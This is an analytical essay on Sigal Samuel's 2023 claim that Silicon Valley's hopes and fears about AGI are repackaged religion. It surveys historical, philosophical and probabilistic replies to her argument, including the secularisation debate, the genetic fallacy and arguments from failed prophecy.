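# Is belief in AGI a religion? Sigal Samuel's 2023 essay and the replies to its argument

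## What Samuel argued in 2023

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI system that can match human problem-solving ability across many domains. Several companies are trying to build it. Some of their leaders expect it to cure diseases, lengthen lives and perhaps abolish death, and some of the same leaders think it could kill everyone. Outsiders have often remarked that this sounds like religion. On 7 September 2023, the journalist Sigal Samuel developed that comparison into an argument in her Vox essay *Silicon Valley's vision for AI? It's religion, repackaged*, which also circulated as "Why Silicon Valley AI prophecies just feel like repackaged religion."

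Samuel argues that a lot of the excitement about building a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human at nearly every mental task, "comes down to recycled religious ideas." She adds that most of the secular technologists building AI do not recognise this.

Samuel is a senior reporter at Vox and a former religion editor of The Atlantic. She has a philosophy degree from McGill University, and her books include a novel, *The Mystics of Mile End*, and a children's story about the first female rabbi. Given this background, she is unlikely to use "religious" simply as an insult.

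### The people and the vocabulary

Samuel writes about several overlapping groups. Transhumanists hold that people should use technology to overcome constraints such as ageing, death and limited intelligence. Many expect a singularity, a point at which machine intelligence transforms the world faster than people can foresee. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge took the word from mathematics and physics, where it means a point past which known laws do not hold. Maisonneuve (2010) quotes his forecast that the means to create superhuman intelligence would arrive within thirty years, and that "shortly after, the human era will be ended." Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a young AI researcher, picked up the idea and in 2000 co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. He was excited by the prospect of superintelligent machines but worried about what one might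 do, on purpose or by accident.

Yudkowsky later became the central figure of the rationalists, a community around the forum LessWrong that is devoted to better reasoning and very concerned about the risks of AI. In an essay excerpted in (Roughly) Daily, Robert Cottrell writes that their core belief is that people can teach themselves to think and act more effectively, using techniques mainly from probability theory. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* defines effective altruism (EA), a neighbouring movement, as a community that uses reason and evidence to improve the world as much as possible. Many effective altruists are also longtermists, who believe that the effects of our actions on the long-term future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

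Another term from religious studies is eschatology, a doctrine of last things such as the end of the world, judgment and salvation. Scholars also use the word more broadly. TIME's *Why Silicon Valley’s Vision of the AI Future Should Worry You* (2026) applies it to any set of beliefs about where things are headed and what that implies for the present, including political optimism. Nearly everyone has an eschatology in this broad sense, so finding one in Silicon Valley is no evidence that its beliefs are religious. Samuel's argument needs the narrow sense, which includes a paradise and a judgment.

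### The parallels

Samuel opens with a promise that in ten years you will live in "a sort of paradise," without sickness, ageing or death. You would also have perfect knowledge and be able to leave the Earth and live in the heavens. Preaching Today's *AI’s Hopes and Dreams are Christianity Repackaged*, an entry in a collection of sermon illustrations, reprints the passage, most of which could come from either a preacher or an AI enthusiast.

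Technologists have proposed the things on her list. Eternal life corresponds to mind uploading, the idea that a computer could one day run a person's mind, so that the person lives on digitally after the body fails. Christians have the same hope, but they wait for God to raise the dead. Uploading would instead require a brain scan and a very large computer, and experiments could show that its proponents are wrong about either.

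Samuel also compares AI to a divine judge. She writes that technologists talk about AI as an agent that can decide "with mathematical certainty what's optimal and what's not." This seems the loosest of her comparisons. AI theorists do often describe an ideal agent as one that picks the action with the highest expected value, but an expected value is an average over outcomes the agent is unsure about, so the ideal is a disciplined way to act under uncertainty and doesn't require omniscience. The people most afraid of AI also fear that such an agent would pursue the wrong goal with great skill, and few believers think of the Last Judgment that way. Some technologists may well talk as carelessly as Samuel reports, but then her comparison applies to how they talk and not to the theory.

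Her argument depends more on her claim that technologists see AGI as an endeavour that "guarantees human salvation if it goes well" and spells doom if it goes badly. This lets her treat optimists and pessimists as believers in the same religion, since both think that everything depends on a single coming event. She includes the effective altruist Holden Karnofsky, who argued that we may be living in the "most important century," when humanity could flourish as never before or bring about its own extinction.

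Samuel grants that most of these people speak in secular terms. Her examples are Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Elon Musk, who wants to link human brains to computers. She sees in them a "techno-eschatology," an old story in a new vocabulary. She goes further with effective altruism, comparing the movement itself to a church. It gathers a community around a shared vision of moral life, has prophet-leaders, canonical texts, holidays and rituals, promotes tithing and favours asceticism. This comparison draws on shared practices, such as giving away a tenth of one's income among friends who do the same, as well as shared hopes.

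### The line of descent

Samuel traces a history from religion to belief in AGI, drawing on scholars such as David Noble and Robert Geraci. Similarities alone could be a coincidence, or could come from a common wish not to die. She starts with medieval Catholic thinkers. As Mind Matters' *AI as Refashioned Religion* (2023) summarises her account, they thought technological innovation was worth pursuing because people who make things reflect a God who is also a maker. She points to the Church's role in metallurgy, mills, musical notation, clocks and the printing press, which has led some to call the Church the Silicon Valley of the Middle Ages.

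Samuel turns next to Darwin. Some believers rejected his theory, but others made it part of a larger story of cosmic evolution. The most important of these for Samuel is Pierre Teilhard de Chardin (1881–1955), a French Jesuit and palaeontologist. Teilhard believed that human evolution, helped by technology, would bring about the kingdom of God. According to Samuel, he expected humans and machines to meld and intelligence to explode. He called the end of this process the omega point, "a state of super-consciousness" in which humans merge with the divine and become a new species.

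Samuel then turns from Teilhard to the modern transhumanists and Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist. In his 1999 bestseller *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil predicted that humanity and its computers would be able to "change the nature of mortality in a postbiological future." Teilhard's forecast, without God, looks much like this one. The connection is also documented, since Kurzweil, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the physicist Frank Tipler all took up Teilhard's ideas.

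The links at either end of the chain are weaker. The fact that medieval churchmen built mills and a Jesuit hoped for an omega point does not show that an engineer training neural networks in 2023 got any expectations from them. Other critics point to science fiction instead. Dylan Baker, lead research engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, said in remarks carried by the National Catholic Reporter that AI's leaders are often engaged in "magical fantastical thinking informed by a lot of sci-fi" from their formative years. Science fiction has borrowed heavily from religion, so Baker and Samuel could both be right. In that case, though, many technologists got the religious ideas indirectly, through science fiction, and it is harder to say how much of the original survives.

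### The bet and the warning

Samuel then reduces the whole outlook to a practical argument: the world we know may end soon, but something might still rescue us, and we have to gamble on it. With so much at risk, we should "ante up and go all in on our bet."

This is close to the wager of Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician who argued that the chance of an infinite reward makes belief in God prudent, even if that chance is small. The expected value of a bet is the chance of winning multiplied by the size of the prize, so a big enough prize makes up for a small chance. A project with one chance in a thousand of saving eight billion lives has an expected value of eight million lives, and almost no other way of spending money can match that.

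High stakes alone do not justify going "all in." The bet also has to be better than the alternatives, and placing it must not make the disaster more likely. Building AGI may not meet that last condition, since believers themselves say that the machine that might save everyone might also kill everyone. Somebody who accepts Samuel's first step can reasonably conclude that nobody should build it. Yudkowsky does, and in 2023 he called for an indefinite worldwide halt to the largest training runs. Samuel's summary describes the founders of AI companies better than the people most frightened of AI. It could include Yudkowsky if seeking a treaty counted as a bet, but then it would also include anyone facing an emergency.

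The warning in the essay comes from Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London who works on the ethics of military AI. "We have to be careful with what narratives we buy into," Schwarz told Vox. Religious talk involves something sacred, she said, and the sacred is dangerous because people may think it "worth doing the worst things for." On this reasoning, a person who bets that AGI will save humanity may accept almost any harm along the way.

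Schwarz says that the sacred *can* enable harm. To show that it has done so here, a critic would need an example of people doing something for AGI that money, rivalry or ordinary ambition would not have led them to do anyway. Her point holds whether or not the belief in AGI is true. If AGI were about to arrive and could end disease, people might still commit crimes in its name, perhaps more readily.

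### Suspicion from inside the industry

Some of the people building AI shared the suspicion, including Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In March 2023, six months before the essay, he wrote on Twitter that he sometimes thought a lot of the enthusiasm for AGI was "misplaced religious impulses from people brought up in a secular culture." Samuel quotes him, and the remark helps her case because he had no obvious reason to embarrass his own field. But he was criticizing the "breathless enthusiasm" for AGI. He went on helping to run Anthropic, a leading AI company, so he evidently did not think that the enthusiasts' religious impulses settled what the machines would be able to do.

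Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said something similar in a 2024 essay on the benefits of AI, where he explained why he had until then avoided the subject. He did not want to sound like a propagandist or take on "sci-fi baggage" such as uploaded minds, and he was often "turned off" by AI leaders who talk as if they were each "a prophet leading their people to salvation." He called such thinking dangerous and "quasi-religious," though neither he nor the other Anthropic founder took the religious comparison as a reason to stop their work. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), a study of AGI and corporate authority, treats his criticism as a rhetorical manoeuvre in which he presents himself as having seen through the hype and then supplies pages of it. The study has a point about the genre, but a person can dislike prophetic talk and still believe that something enormous is coming.

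### Does she say the beliefs are false?

Samuel links the excitement to religion in phrases of differing strength. When she hears "echoes of religion" in Silicon Valley, she claims only a resemblance. "Recycled" adds that the ideas came from religion. "Comes down to" is stronger still, because it suggests that little besides religious ideas lies behind the excitement. But she is describing a mood, "a lot of the excitement," and none of these phrases amounts to an argument that AGI is impossible or far off.

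Samuel asserts that the ideas have religious ancestors and that most people who hold them do not know it. This suggests that they should examine what they believe, as does Schwarz's advice about narratives. She at most suggests that the beliefs are mistaken. Her later work supports this milder reading. In Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), she calls the choice of what humanity should become "a moral question, even a spiritual one," and wants a better spiritual answer than the technologists'.

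In an early response, Mind Matters, a site sympathetic to Christianity, found Samuel's case for the religious roots compelling but put the word "religious" in quotation marks. It cited the writer Wesley J. Smith to argue that transhumanism is not a form of Christianity. Smith says transhumanists are materialists who think people can achieve immortality, while Christians believe in a fallen world and receive eternal life as God's mercy. Samuel's history could still be right, because a movement can contradict the religion it grew out of. But the contrast does weaken any claim that the two creeds are fundamentally the same. The article concludes that AI fails as a religion, which is more than Samuel had said.

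Emily Gorcenski, a computational mathematician and data scientist, credited Samuel in her long November 2023 essay *Making God* with having covered the same ground in far fewer words, "though perhaps glossing over some of the political aspects." Gorcenski addressed those aspects by tying the dream of artificial life to American Manifest Destiny and to the neoreactionary movement, which favours rule by an elite. She also argued that talk of extinction helps AI companies draw regulators away from unemployment, misinformation and social injustice. This last argument is in tension with the claim that belief in AGI is religious. If executives warn of doom in order to manage regulators, they may not believe the warnings, and their behaviour would need a different explanation from that of sincere believers.

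Gorcenski was also more willing than Samuel to say that the believers are wrong. She listed decades of failed promises in AI research and wrote that "we are not close" to AGI, a judgment that looks much less certain now than it did in 2023. A friend who had escaped an evangelical cult told her that one way to recognise a cult is to ask whether the group could replace its leader without falling apart. She applied this test to OpenAI, where most of the staff threatened to quit in November 2023 unless the board brought Altman back. But employees with a financial stake in the company had a simpler reason to want him back.

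No transhumanist, rationalist or effective altruist seems to have published a full-length reply to Samuel by name. The strongest replies to her argument were addressed to other people who made it, and some were written years before her essay.

Those answers address different parts of her argument, which contains three claims that could be true or false independently. The claim of descent is that hopes and fears about AGI came from religion by way of transhumanism. Historians can check that, but anyone using it to argue against AGI must also explain why an idea's origin should count against its truth. The claim of resemblance is that predictions about AGI look like religious prophecies of the end of the world. This is relevant to whether AGI will arrive only if such prophecies have a bad record. Gorcenski stresses that premise, while Samuel mostly leaves readers to supply it. The claim of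 function is that belief in AGI gives people a community, a purpose and a reason for sacrifice, as a religion does. That could be true even if the believers are right about AGI.

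## Does a religious origin count against a belief?

Samuel drew part of her history from David Noble, a historian of technology whose claim was bolder than hers. In *The Religion of Technology* (1997), Noble argued that religious expectations inspired the West's enthusiasm for machines and remain part of it. He wrote that he meant this "literally and historically", in a passage quoted in the essay *Algorithms Who Art in Apps, Hallowed Be Thy Code*. He explained that technology and religion grew up together and that religious belief still pervades technological work.

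Noble's history starts in medieval Benedictine monasteries, which had mills, clocks and forges. Writers there began to treat the useful arts as a way to recover the perfection that Adam lost. Earlier Christians had seen those arts as a distraction, or at best a comfort for fallen people. *Visionaries fulfilling the divine plan*, Scialabba's review of the book, lists some of the people Noble places in this tradition, from the twelfth-century prophet Joachim of Fiore through Francis Bacon, Kepler and Newton to the staff of NASA and the AI laboratories. Noble's chapter on AI, "The Immortal Mind," discusses Daniel Crevier, who argued that a mind could arise from matter and still survive death, because a machine could take over from the body. Noble jokingly compared this to Christ's resurrection in a new body.

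Michael Barnes, a professor of religious studies, thought Noble had reversed cause and effect. In Metanexus' *Review of David F. Noble's "The Religion of Technology"*, he pointed out that the horse collar, better glassmaking and the spread of windmills all came before Joachim's prophecies. He suggested that people wanted the machines anyway, and gave religious reasons because their neighbours might otherwise have suspected them of worldliness or magic. Barnes also complained that Noble doesn't indicate what proportion of engineers held the beliefs he describes. This is a serious problem for the chapter on AI, because quotations from a dozen eminent people can show that a hope existed but not how much of the research depended on it.

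In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Robert Geraci (2010), another scholar of religion, compares popular books by Moravec and Kurzweil with the Jewish writings 1 Enoch, 4 Ezra and 2 Baruch, the letters of Paul and the Book of Revelation. The ancient writers divide the world between good and evil, while Moravec and Kurzweil divide a person into a valuable mind and a body that holds it back. Both groups feel alienated from the world as it is. In the ancient texts good people suffer under evil powers, and in the modern ones we learn slowly, forget quickly and then die, which Moravec calls a "wanton loss of knowledge and function."

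Both also think that rescue is close and certain. In the ancient texts, God has planned it. In the modern ones, evolution will bring it, helped by what Kurzweil calls the Law of Accelerating Returns, under which technology must grow exponentially. The rescue brings a new world, either God's kingdom or cyberspace, where people live for ever in new bodies that are angelic in the ancient texts and robotic or virtual in the modern ones. The dead come back too. Moravec and Kurzweil think that powerful computers could simulate dead people so closely that the copies would be as good as the originals.

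This is a close match, but only with a few popular books published between 1988 and 2005. Geraci himself notes that the roboticist Kevin Warwick expected people to add computers to their brains and keep their bodies. Someone who hopes AGI will cure cancer, or fears that it will kill everyone, need not believe in uploading or digital resurrection. *Algorithms Who Art in Apps* adds that the religion of technology seems to have no last judgment, which is a major part of Revelation.

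### Influence and likeness

Two authors can say similar things because one read the other or because both were working on the same problem, and only the first counts as descent. The essayist Meghan O'Gieblyn, who studied theology at a fundamentalist Bible college before losing her faith and discovering Kurzweil, gives examples of both kinds of similarity in *The Religious Foundations of Transhumanism* (The Nation, 2024).

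Her example of descent is the word "transhuman." It first appeared in English in an 1814 translation of Dante's *Paradiso*, where the poet rises into heaven and feels his body change into something no words can describe. Teilhard, a priest, used the word in the 1940s, and his friend, the biologist Julian Huxley, then used "transhumanism" for a secular version of the idea. Their friendship is documented, and O'Gieblyn reports the common view that Huxley got the term from Teilhard. She marks the link between Dante and Teilhard as a guess with the words "I imagine." The English translation probably had little influence on Teilhard, since he wrote in French. Even if every link held, the links would show only where the word came from, and people often keep a word while changing what they believe.

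O'Gieblyn also noticed that Kurzweil compares a mind to the pattern in a river, which stays the same while the water changes. Origen of Alexandria, a third-century theologian, had described the soul as a pattern to explain how God could raise a body that had rotted away. She doubts that transhumanists were reading the church fathers. A simpler explanation is that anyone who hopes to survive the loss of their body has to say what makes the survivor the same person, and a lasting pattern is one of the few answers.

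The link between Teilhard and Kurzweil is less secure than Samuel's account suggests. Wiley (2017), in *Theologies of Information*, compares the six stages into which each man divides cosmic history. Teilhard goes from the earth to life, brains, humankind, a web of thought around the planet and finally a cosmic consciousness. Kurzweil goes from physics and chemistry to life, brains, technology, the singularity and a universe that "wakes up." Wiley thinks Kurzweil must have known of Teilhard, who was fashionable in Silicon Valley in the 1990s, but Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* never mentions him in some six hundred pages. The similarity of the early stages is weak evidence of influence, because any history of the universe puts matter before life and life before brains. The similarity of the final stage is stronger evidence, since nothing in biology or computer science requires the universe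 to wake up.

Geraci's comparison with Japan is better evidence of religious influence. Japanese engineers build robots too, but Shinto allows spiritual power to reside in made objects, and Buddhists can include robots among the things that have the potential for enlightenment. Shinto priests sometimes performed rites when factories installed their first robots. In Geraci's account, the Japanese tend to welcome robots as partners in this life, while Moravec and Kurzweil want to escape into them. This difference is roughly what we would expect if religious surroundings shape what people hope for from machines. But Japan and America differ in many other ways, and two countries are a small sample.

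### When an origin matters

Even if historians could document every link, it would be a mistake to conclude that AGI is impossible or that fears of it are baseless. Philosophers call this the genetic fallacy, which means judging whether a belief is true only by where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake seizing its own tail, and benzene does have a ring structure. Noble's book contains plenty of other examples. Newton's religious hopes, for instance, do not count against his mechanics. The American space programme's rockets reached the Moon, and Barnes grants that many of its engineers were religious and happy to connect their faith with their work.

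A belief's origin matters when it would have produced the belief whether or not the belief was true. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees may happen to be right, but nobody can learn the temperature from it. In probability theory, the fact that people believe something is evidence for it only if they would be more likely to believe it if it were true than if it were false. Suppose a Christian culture leads nine in ten technologists to expect a paradise whether or not one is coming. Their expectation is equally likely in either case, so it should not change anyone's estimate of the chance that a paradise is coming.

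A ratio of one leaves the estimate unchanged. A critic who shows that believers would have held their belief whether or not it was true removes a reason to agree with them, but gives no reason to think them wrong. The critic must then look at whatever other evidence is available.

This use of history also assumes that religion is a poor guide to the truth, and not everyone agrees. In *James Hughes on Apocalypticism and Millennialism*, Lincoln Cannon (2008) discusses the technological future in Mormon terms and treats scripture as useful advice about it. A reader like him could count a belief's religious origin in its favor.

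### Was progress stolen from religion?

Philosophers had a similar argument about the idea of progress long before the one about AGI. In *Meaning in History* (1949), the German philosopher Karl Löwith claimed that modern theories of history are Christian theology in secular form. He thought the ancients had not presumed to find an ultimate meaning in history, but Christians did because they expected history to end in salvation. In his account, modern thinkers removed God but still saw history as an advance towards fulfilment, now through humanity's own efforts.

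If Löwith was right, people who claim to rest their beliefs on reason alone have misunderstood where those beliefs come from. Samuel makes much the same complaint about technologists who do not recognise their religious inheritance. The mistake is embarrassing for them, but medicine, for example, could still be improving even if the belief that it is has a religious origin.

Hans Blumenberg, another German philosopher, replied in 1964 that modern thinkers had not stolen the idea of progress from Christianity. He developed the reply in *The Legitimacy of the Modern Age* (English translation 1983), and the title of its first part describes secularisation as a "category of historical wrong." He objected that Löwith treats an idea as property that Christianity owned and modern people took without permission. The ideas of the Messiah and of progress also differ in kind, since the Messiah ends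 history from outside, while progress happens within history and depends on human choices.

Blumenberg explained the likeness differently. Christianity taught Europeans to expect an answer about where all of history is going. The apocalypse then repeatedly failed to arrive, and people slowly came to see history as something they made themselves, through discoveries that built on one another. The idea of progress grew out of that experience, and people then used it to answer the old question. In *Una reevaluación del debate Löwith-Blumenberg*, Torbidoni explains that Löwith saw a "transposition" of Christian content, while Blumenberg saw a "reoccupation" of an empty place. In his view, progress was reasonable as a claim that knowledge accumulates, but became unreasonable when people used it to give the universe a purpose.

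Detlaf continues the dispute in *Karl Löwith's secularization thesis in the light of Hans Blumenberg's critique*, which defends Löwith against the charge that he treated ideas as fixed substances. Whoever is right about the Middle Ages, a critic of AGI can use Blumenberg's account to ask a more precise question than where the idea came from, namely which parts of it rest on evidence and which are there because people still want what religion promised.

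### Apocalypse and extinction

Thomas Moynihan, a historian of ideas and visiting researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, took up that question about the AI debate in *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*, a 2024 essay for the magazine Noema. He was responding to commentators who had called the quarrels around OpenAI a "religious schism," and he does not address Samuel. He concedes that the debate resembles a religious one. People who want to speed AI up and people who want to slow it down both believe that a threshold may be near, beyond which everything recognisably human could dissolve. Moynihan finds the same belief, and the same split over it, in Christian thought about perfection.

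The Greek word for "perfect" is closely related to the words for "end" and "die," and theologians emphasized the connection. In the fourth century Gregory of Nyssa warned against reaching the limit of perfection too quickly. The Brethren of the Free Spirit, a later Christian movement whose members Moynihan calls the accelerationists of their day, wanted to reach it at once and tried to become divine by abandoning moral restraint.

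His most interesting comparison is between superintelligence and God's omnipotence. Some Muslim and Christian theologians, including William of Ockham, disliked the idea that God had to act according to reasons humans could follow. They imagined a being that could do anything to matter or minds. They distinguished God's "absolute" power, meaning everything God could do, from "ordered" power, meaning what God does without acting immorally or revoking the laws of nature. AI researchers similarly distinguish an unaligned superintelligence, which might turn the world into paperclips if someone gave it that goal, from an aligned one, which acts in a way consistent with human interests.

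Moynihan does not show that anyone at an AI laboratory got this idea from Ockham, and they could easily have reached it without him. Anybody who wonders what an immensely powerful agent that did not share our morals might do will end up with a similar list of horrors. Unlike the engineers, the theologians could also take comfort in their belief that God had already chosen to act well.

Moynihan then distinguishes apocalypse from extinction. An apocalypse completes the moral order of the universe by rewarding the good, punishing the wicked, and showing that history had a purpose. In an extinction, the creatures who cared about good and evil disappear, so nobody is left to be vindicated, and the physical universe carries on without them. In a 2020 book, he had argued that the idea of extinction is distinctly modern, and that earlier commentators missed how new it was because they were looking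 for continuity with religion.

The ending people expect may also affect what they do. Petrova (2026), in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, reports on a psychological study which found that people's stories about the end of the world affect whether they want to prevent global crises or ignore them. A person who expects God to put everything right after a catastrophe has less reason to prevent it than one who expects nothing afterwards.

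Moynihan's distinction works well for someone who only fears that AI will kill everyone, but less well for someone who also believes AI will give us paradise if we survive. Samuel's comparison covered both outcomes, and the expectation of paradise still looks like a religious apocalypse.

Moynihan largely agrees, and he sees the religious inheritance in the hopeful half of the belief. Some people seem to expect that an aligned AGI would settle every disagreement and provide a final, perfect answer to how we should live, which humanity should then lock in and spread through the universe. He thinks this is the Christian millennium again, and a mistake, because a value that nobody could ever revise would not be worth much, and history will go on for as long as there are reasoning beings to argue. He would prefer to make the world "survivable rather than solved." He names no one else who holds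 the view, so it is hard to tell how common it is, but he says he may have overreached in the same way when he ended his own book with the triumph of intellect over nature.

He still thinks AI systems can present extreme and even existential risks, and that people should watch for religious distortions because they need to think clearly about those risks.

### How transhumanists tell their own history

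Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, traces transhumanism mostly to secular sources. In *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005), he begins with the ancient wish to escape death, but says that transhumanism has its roots in "rational humanism," which relies on science and critical reason rather than religious revelation. The forerunners he names include Francis Bacon; the Marquis de Condorcet, who wondered whether medicine could lengthen life without limit; and Benjamin Franklin, who wished someone could preserve him in a cask of Madeira and wake him in a later century. He traces the idea of the singularity to remarks by the mathematician John von Neumann and to the statistician I. J. Good.

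Bostrom concedes that there is an "eschatological version" of the singularity, which came from Teilhard by way of Tipler, but he denies that it matters much. The ideas "have not caught on" among transhumanists, he writes, and current cosmology contradicts Tipler's prediction that the universe will collapse. He wants people to think about the fate of intelligent life without "wishful thinking or mysticism."

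O'Gieblyn complains that histories like this leave religion out, and one of Bostrom's quotations supports her. He quotes a passage from Pico della Mirandola's *Oration on the Dignity of Man* (1486) in which God tells man to shape himself into whatever he prefers, but he doesn't mention that the speaker is God. He does discuss myths that warn against ambition, such as the fall of Icarus and later tales in which mystics suffer for making a golem, a man of clay. The fear of overreaching therefore has religious origins too, so anyone who dismisses the idea of AGI because of its origins should be equally suspicious of a feeling that humans ought not to build such things.

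James Hughes, a sociologist who helped run the same association, conceded far more. In *Millennial tendencies in responses to apocalyptic threats*, Hughes (2008) defines millennialism as the expectation that this world will be destroyed and replaced by a perfect one, and that a redeemer will cast down the wicked. He finds versions of it in secular hopes and fears about technology, and says it leads people to overestimate or underestimate catastrophic risks. Cannon lists the four dangers Hughes identifies: utopian optimism, apocalyptic pessimism, passive fatalism, and the belief that only one's own group can save the world. Hughes classed Yudkowsky's institute as messianic. His chapter appeared in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom co-edited, so people who worried about extinction were discussing the religious comparison in print fifteen years before Samuel's essay.

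Hughes denied that the comparison justifies dismissing the subject as "millennial hysteria." He thought that people who knew the typical errors could separate "grounded assessments" of risk from the cultural baggage and still use the energy that millennial hopes provide.

Hughes also complicates the claim that belief in AGI descends from Christianity. He calls the millennial impulse "pancultural" and finds it in China and India, and in revolutionary socialism and fascism. If so, Moravec and Kurzweil might have arrived at something like Revelation without Christian influence. But this makes the charge of bias more serious, because a tendency that appears in so many places, among people with such different beliefs about the facts, seems not to respond to the facts.

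### Which beliefs it affects

How much a religious origin matters depends on the belief about AGI. Good argued in 1965 that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, and could set off an "intelligence explosion." A sceptic can ask whether each improvement would be harder to find than the last. That is an engineering question, and the history of Christianity has no bearing on the answer. The same is true of whether a powerful AI could escape human control, which researchers can study by building and testing systems.

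A religious origin counts more against beliefs that have little independent evidence: that the singularity is inevitable, that it must end in either paradise or doom, or that a machine could finish the work of ethics. Kurzweil's last epoch is the clearest case. He supports his forecast with data on the exponential growth of computing, but Teilhard had reached much the same ending by the late 1930s by combining evolution with his Catholic faith. Since Teilhard reached a similar conclusion without the computing data, the data may not be why people find it convincing.

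## Does resemblance to failed prophecies make AGI unlikely?

For thousands of years people have announced that the world was about to end, or that a better one was about to begin, and so far they have been wrong. This record gives a quick reason to doubt forecasts about AGI, whatever their source. Around 2010 a LessWrong user called taw told the forum's readers that beliefs in "coming of a new world, be it good or evil" had a success rate of 0%, so people should dismiss the singularity too.

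Taw was relying on what forecasters call the outside view, which means judging a claim by the record of similar claims (its reference class). The inside view means judging a claim by its own details. Yudkowsky's reply to taw, *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, describes a few experiments in which the outside view does much better. In one, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it, which is also when they said they had finished similar work in the past.

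Yudkowsky accepted these results but denied that they supported taw's argument. A student's next essay resembles the past ones as closely as they resemble each other, and the same habits produce all of them. He saw no comparable set of past cases for self-improving AI. The economist Robin Hanson had compared it with earlier jumps in growth. By Hanson's figures, farming populations doubled every 860 years and the modern economy doubles about every 15. He extrapolated that the economy would double every week or two after the next jump. Yudkowsky would instead have compared self-improving AI with the origin of life and the start of human design, two changes that made everything before them a poor guide to what followed.

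Three people used different reference classes and reached different forecasts, and each class suited the view its author already held. Yudkowsky called this "reference class tennis." No one would know until afterwards whether AI had resembled the invention of farming, the origin of life or the apocalypse in the Book of Daniel. He preferred to reason about causes and make "weak, vague predictions."

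Hanson objected in the comments that he had never tried to end the discussion. He argued that the inside and outside views differ by degree, and that ideas such as "intelligence" and "self-improving" also need a track record. That demand is fair, because people who reason about causes decades ahead have often been wrong, and Yudkowsky's barrel argument doesn't remove the need for a track record. Taw's reference class is also more defensible than Yudkowsky allowed. Geraci's parallels suggest that the people forecasting AGI may share wishes and fears with readers of the Book of Daniel, even though the machines have little in common with the book. If those wishes produced the forecasts, the old failures are relevant as evidence about the forecasters.

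### How much a bad record proves

Suppose 100 people have prophesied a new world and all of them were wrong. The next prophecy could still come true, just as a river that has not flooded in a hundred years could still flood. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace estimated such chances by adding one to the number of successes and two to the number of trials, then dividing the first by the second. This gives 1/102, or about 1%.

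Suppose the next prophet has evidence that is 20 times more likely to turn up if the prophecy is true than if it is false. Multiplying the earlier odds of 1 to 101 by 20 gives 20 to 101, a probability of about 17%. If the prophet offers only sincerity, urgency and a crowd of clever followers, the probability stays at 1%, because the failed prophets had those too.

A sceptic can therefore demand strong evidence, but still has to consider it. The starting probability also depends heavily on which cases are counted. If the arrival of farming and of industry count as two successes, Laplace's rule gives 3/104, or about 3%, and the same evidence raises that to 37%. If the hundred prophets were all repeating one older prophecy, they might count as little more than a single failure, for which the rule gives 1/3.

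Anyone alive to check past predictions of human extinction will find that they all failed, however great the danger was, because nobody would have survived a correct one. This does not explain why predictions of paradise failed, since people would presumably be alive to record a success.

### The visitors in robes

In *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk published on his site Idle Words, the programmer Maciej Cegłowski asked his audience to imagine visitors in strange robes who say that a UFO will arrive in two years and that humanity must prepare. After an hour, their case seems irrefutable. But they live in a remote compound and speak in unison, so people would conclude from experience that they belong to a cult. Cegłowski thought people should judge belief in superintelligence the same way. He called it "Religion 2.0," with a machine that has the attributes of God, a feeling that everyone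 must act now, and a need for money.

This argument differs from taw's because it concerns the believers rather than their record of predictions. Cegłowski took it partly from an essay by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, who had noticed that he found every crank history convincing until he read the next one. Judging the believers is sensible for somebody who cannot judge the arguments, and who therefore has good reason to give little weight to being persuaded. But the robes that believers wear are poor evidence about UFOs, and somebody who can check the claim itself should do so.

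Alexander replied in 2017 with *G.K. Chesterton On AI Risk*, a pastiche of the English Catholic essayist. His Chesterton says it would be reasonable to argue that the Wright brothers will never fly because Leonardo da Vinci couldn't, but "madness to say they will never fly because Daedalus could." Leonardo's failure is evidence about how hard flying machines are to build. The myth of Daedalus, who did fly, shows only that people have long wanted to fly, which does not make flying machines impossible.

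This answers Cegłowski's remark that superintelligent AI resembles a genie from folklore, but it is a weaker answer to taw, who was counting failed predictions, not stories in which somebody succeeded. Alexander also picked legends that technology has since matched, such as breathing underwater, and said little about the many it hasn't. Cegłowski's talk contains one of the best examples for Alexander's side. The alchemists wanted to turn base metals into gold, and physicists can now do it, though the gold comes out radioactive, which would have disappointed the alchemists.

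Cegłowski had also complained that believers in superintelligence must rank AI above malaria and starving children. In reply, the pastiche lists two billion pounds that Bill Gates gave to fight malaria, sixty million that Karnofsky's organisation had moved to the same cause, and 7,500 that Alexander himself donated. (A footnote adds that Cegłowski gives to charity too.) The donations are a good answer to the charge that these people neglect the poor, but they have no bearing on whether superintelligence is coming.

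### A god or an invasion

*The AI messiah* (Briggs, 2022), posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in May, repeated the argument from the record. Briggs imagined a man who announces that God is coming to earth, perhaps in 200 years but perhaps in 20. The man says that if people prepare, they will have heaven on earth, and if they don't, everyone may die or worse. Briggs thought that most arguments for spending heavily on AI safety had this form. He reasoned that humanity had heard many such claims and all had been wrong, so he gave them almost no weight.

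Commenters offered other stories. In 1942, a physicist warns that atomic weapons are coming, whether in ten years or a hundred. In January 2020, a doctor warns that a new disease could kill millions. In 1519, a scout tells the Aztec court about strangers in giant boats. The Aztec priests had often been wrong about the end of the world, but their failures were no evidence against the report of the scout, who had seen the boats.

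These examples show that a warning can sound like prophecy and be right, but not how often that happens, because the commenters chose them knowing how they ended. A fair count would also include warnings about diseases that died out and weapons that nobody managed to build.

Briggs then narrowed his claim to predictions of a "god-like creature" whose arrival brings heaven to those who prepare and death to those who do not. This excludes the bomb and the pandemic, but it leaves a small and mostly religious class of predictions. One commenter asked how many of these claims were independent, since so many come from Christianity. If the claims share a source, their failures do not count as a hundred independent pieces of evidence.

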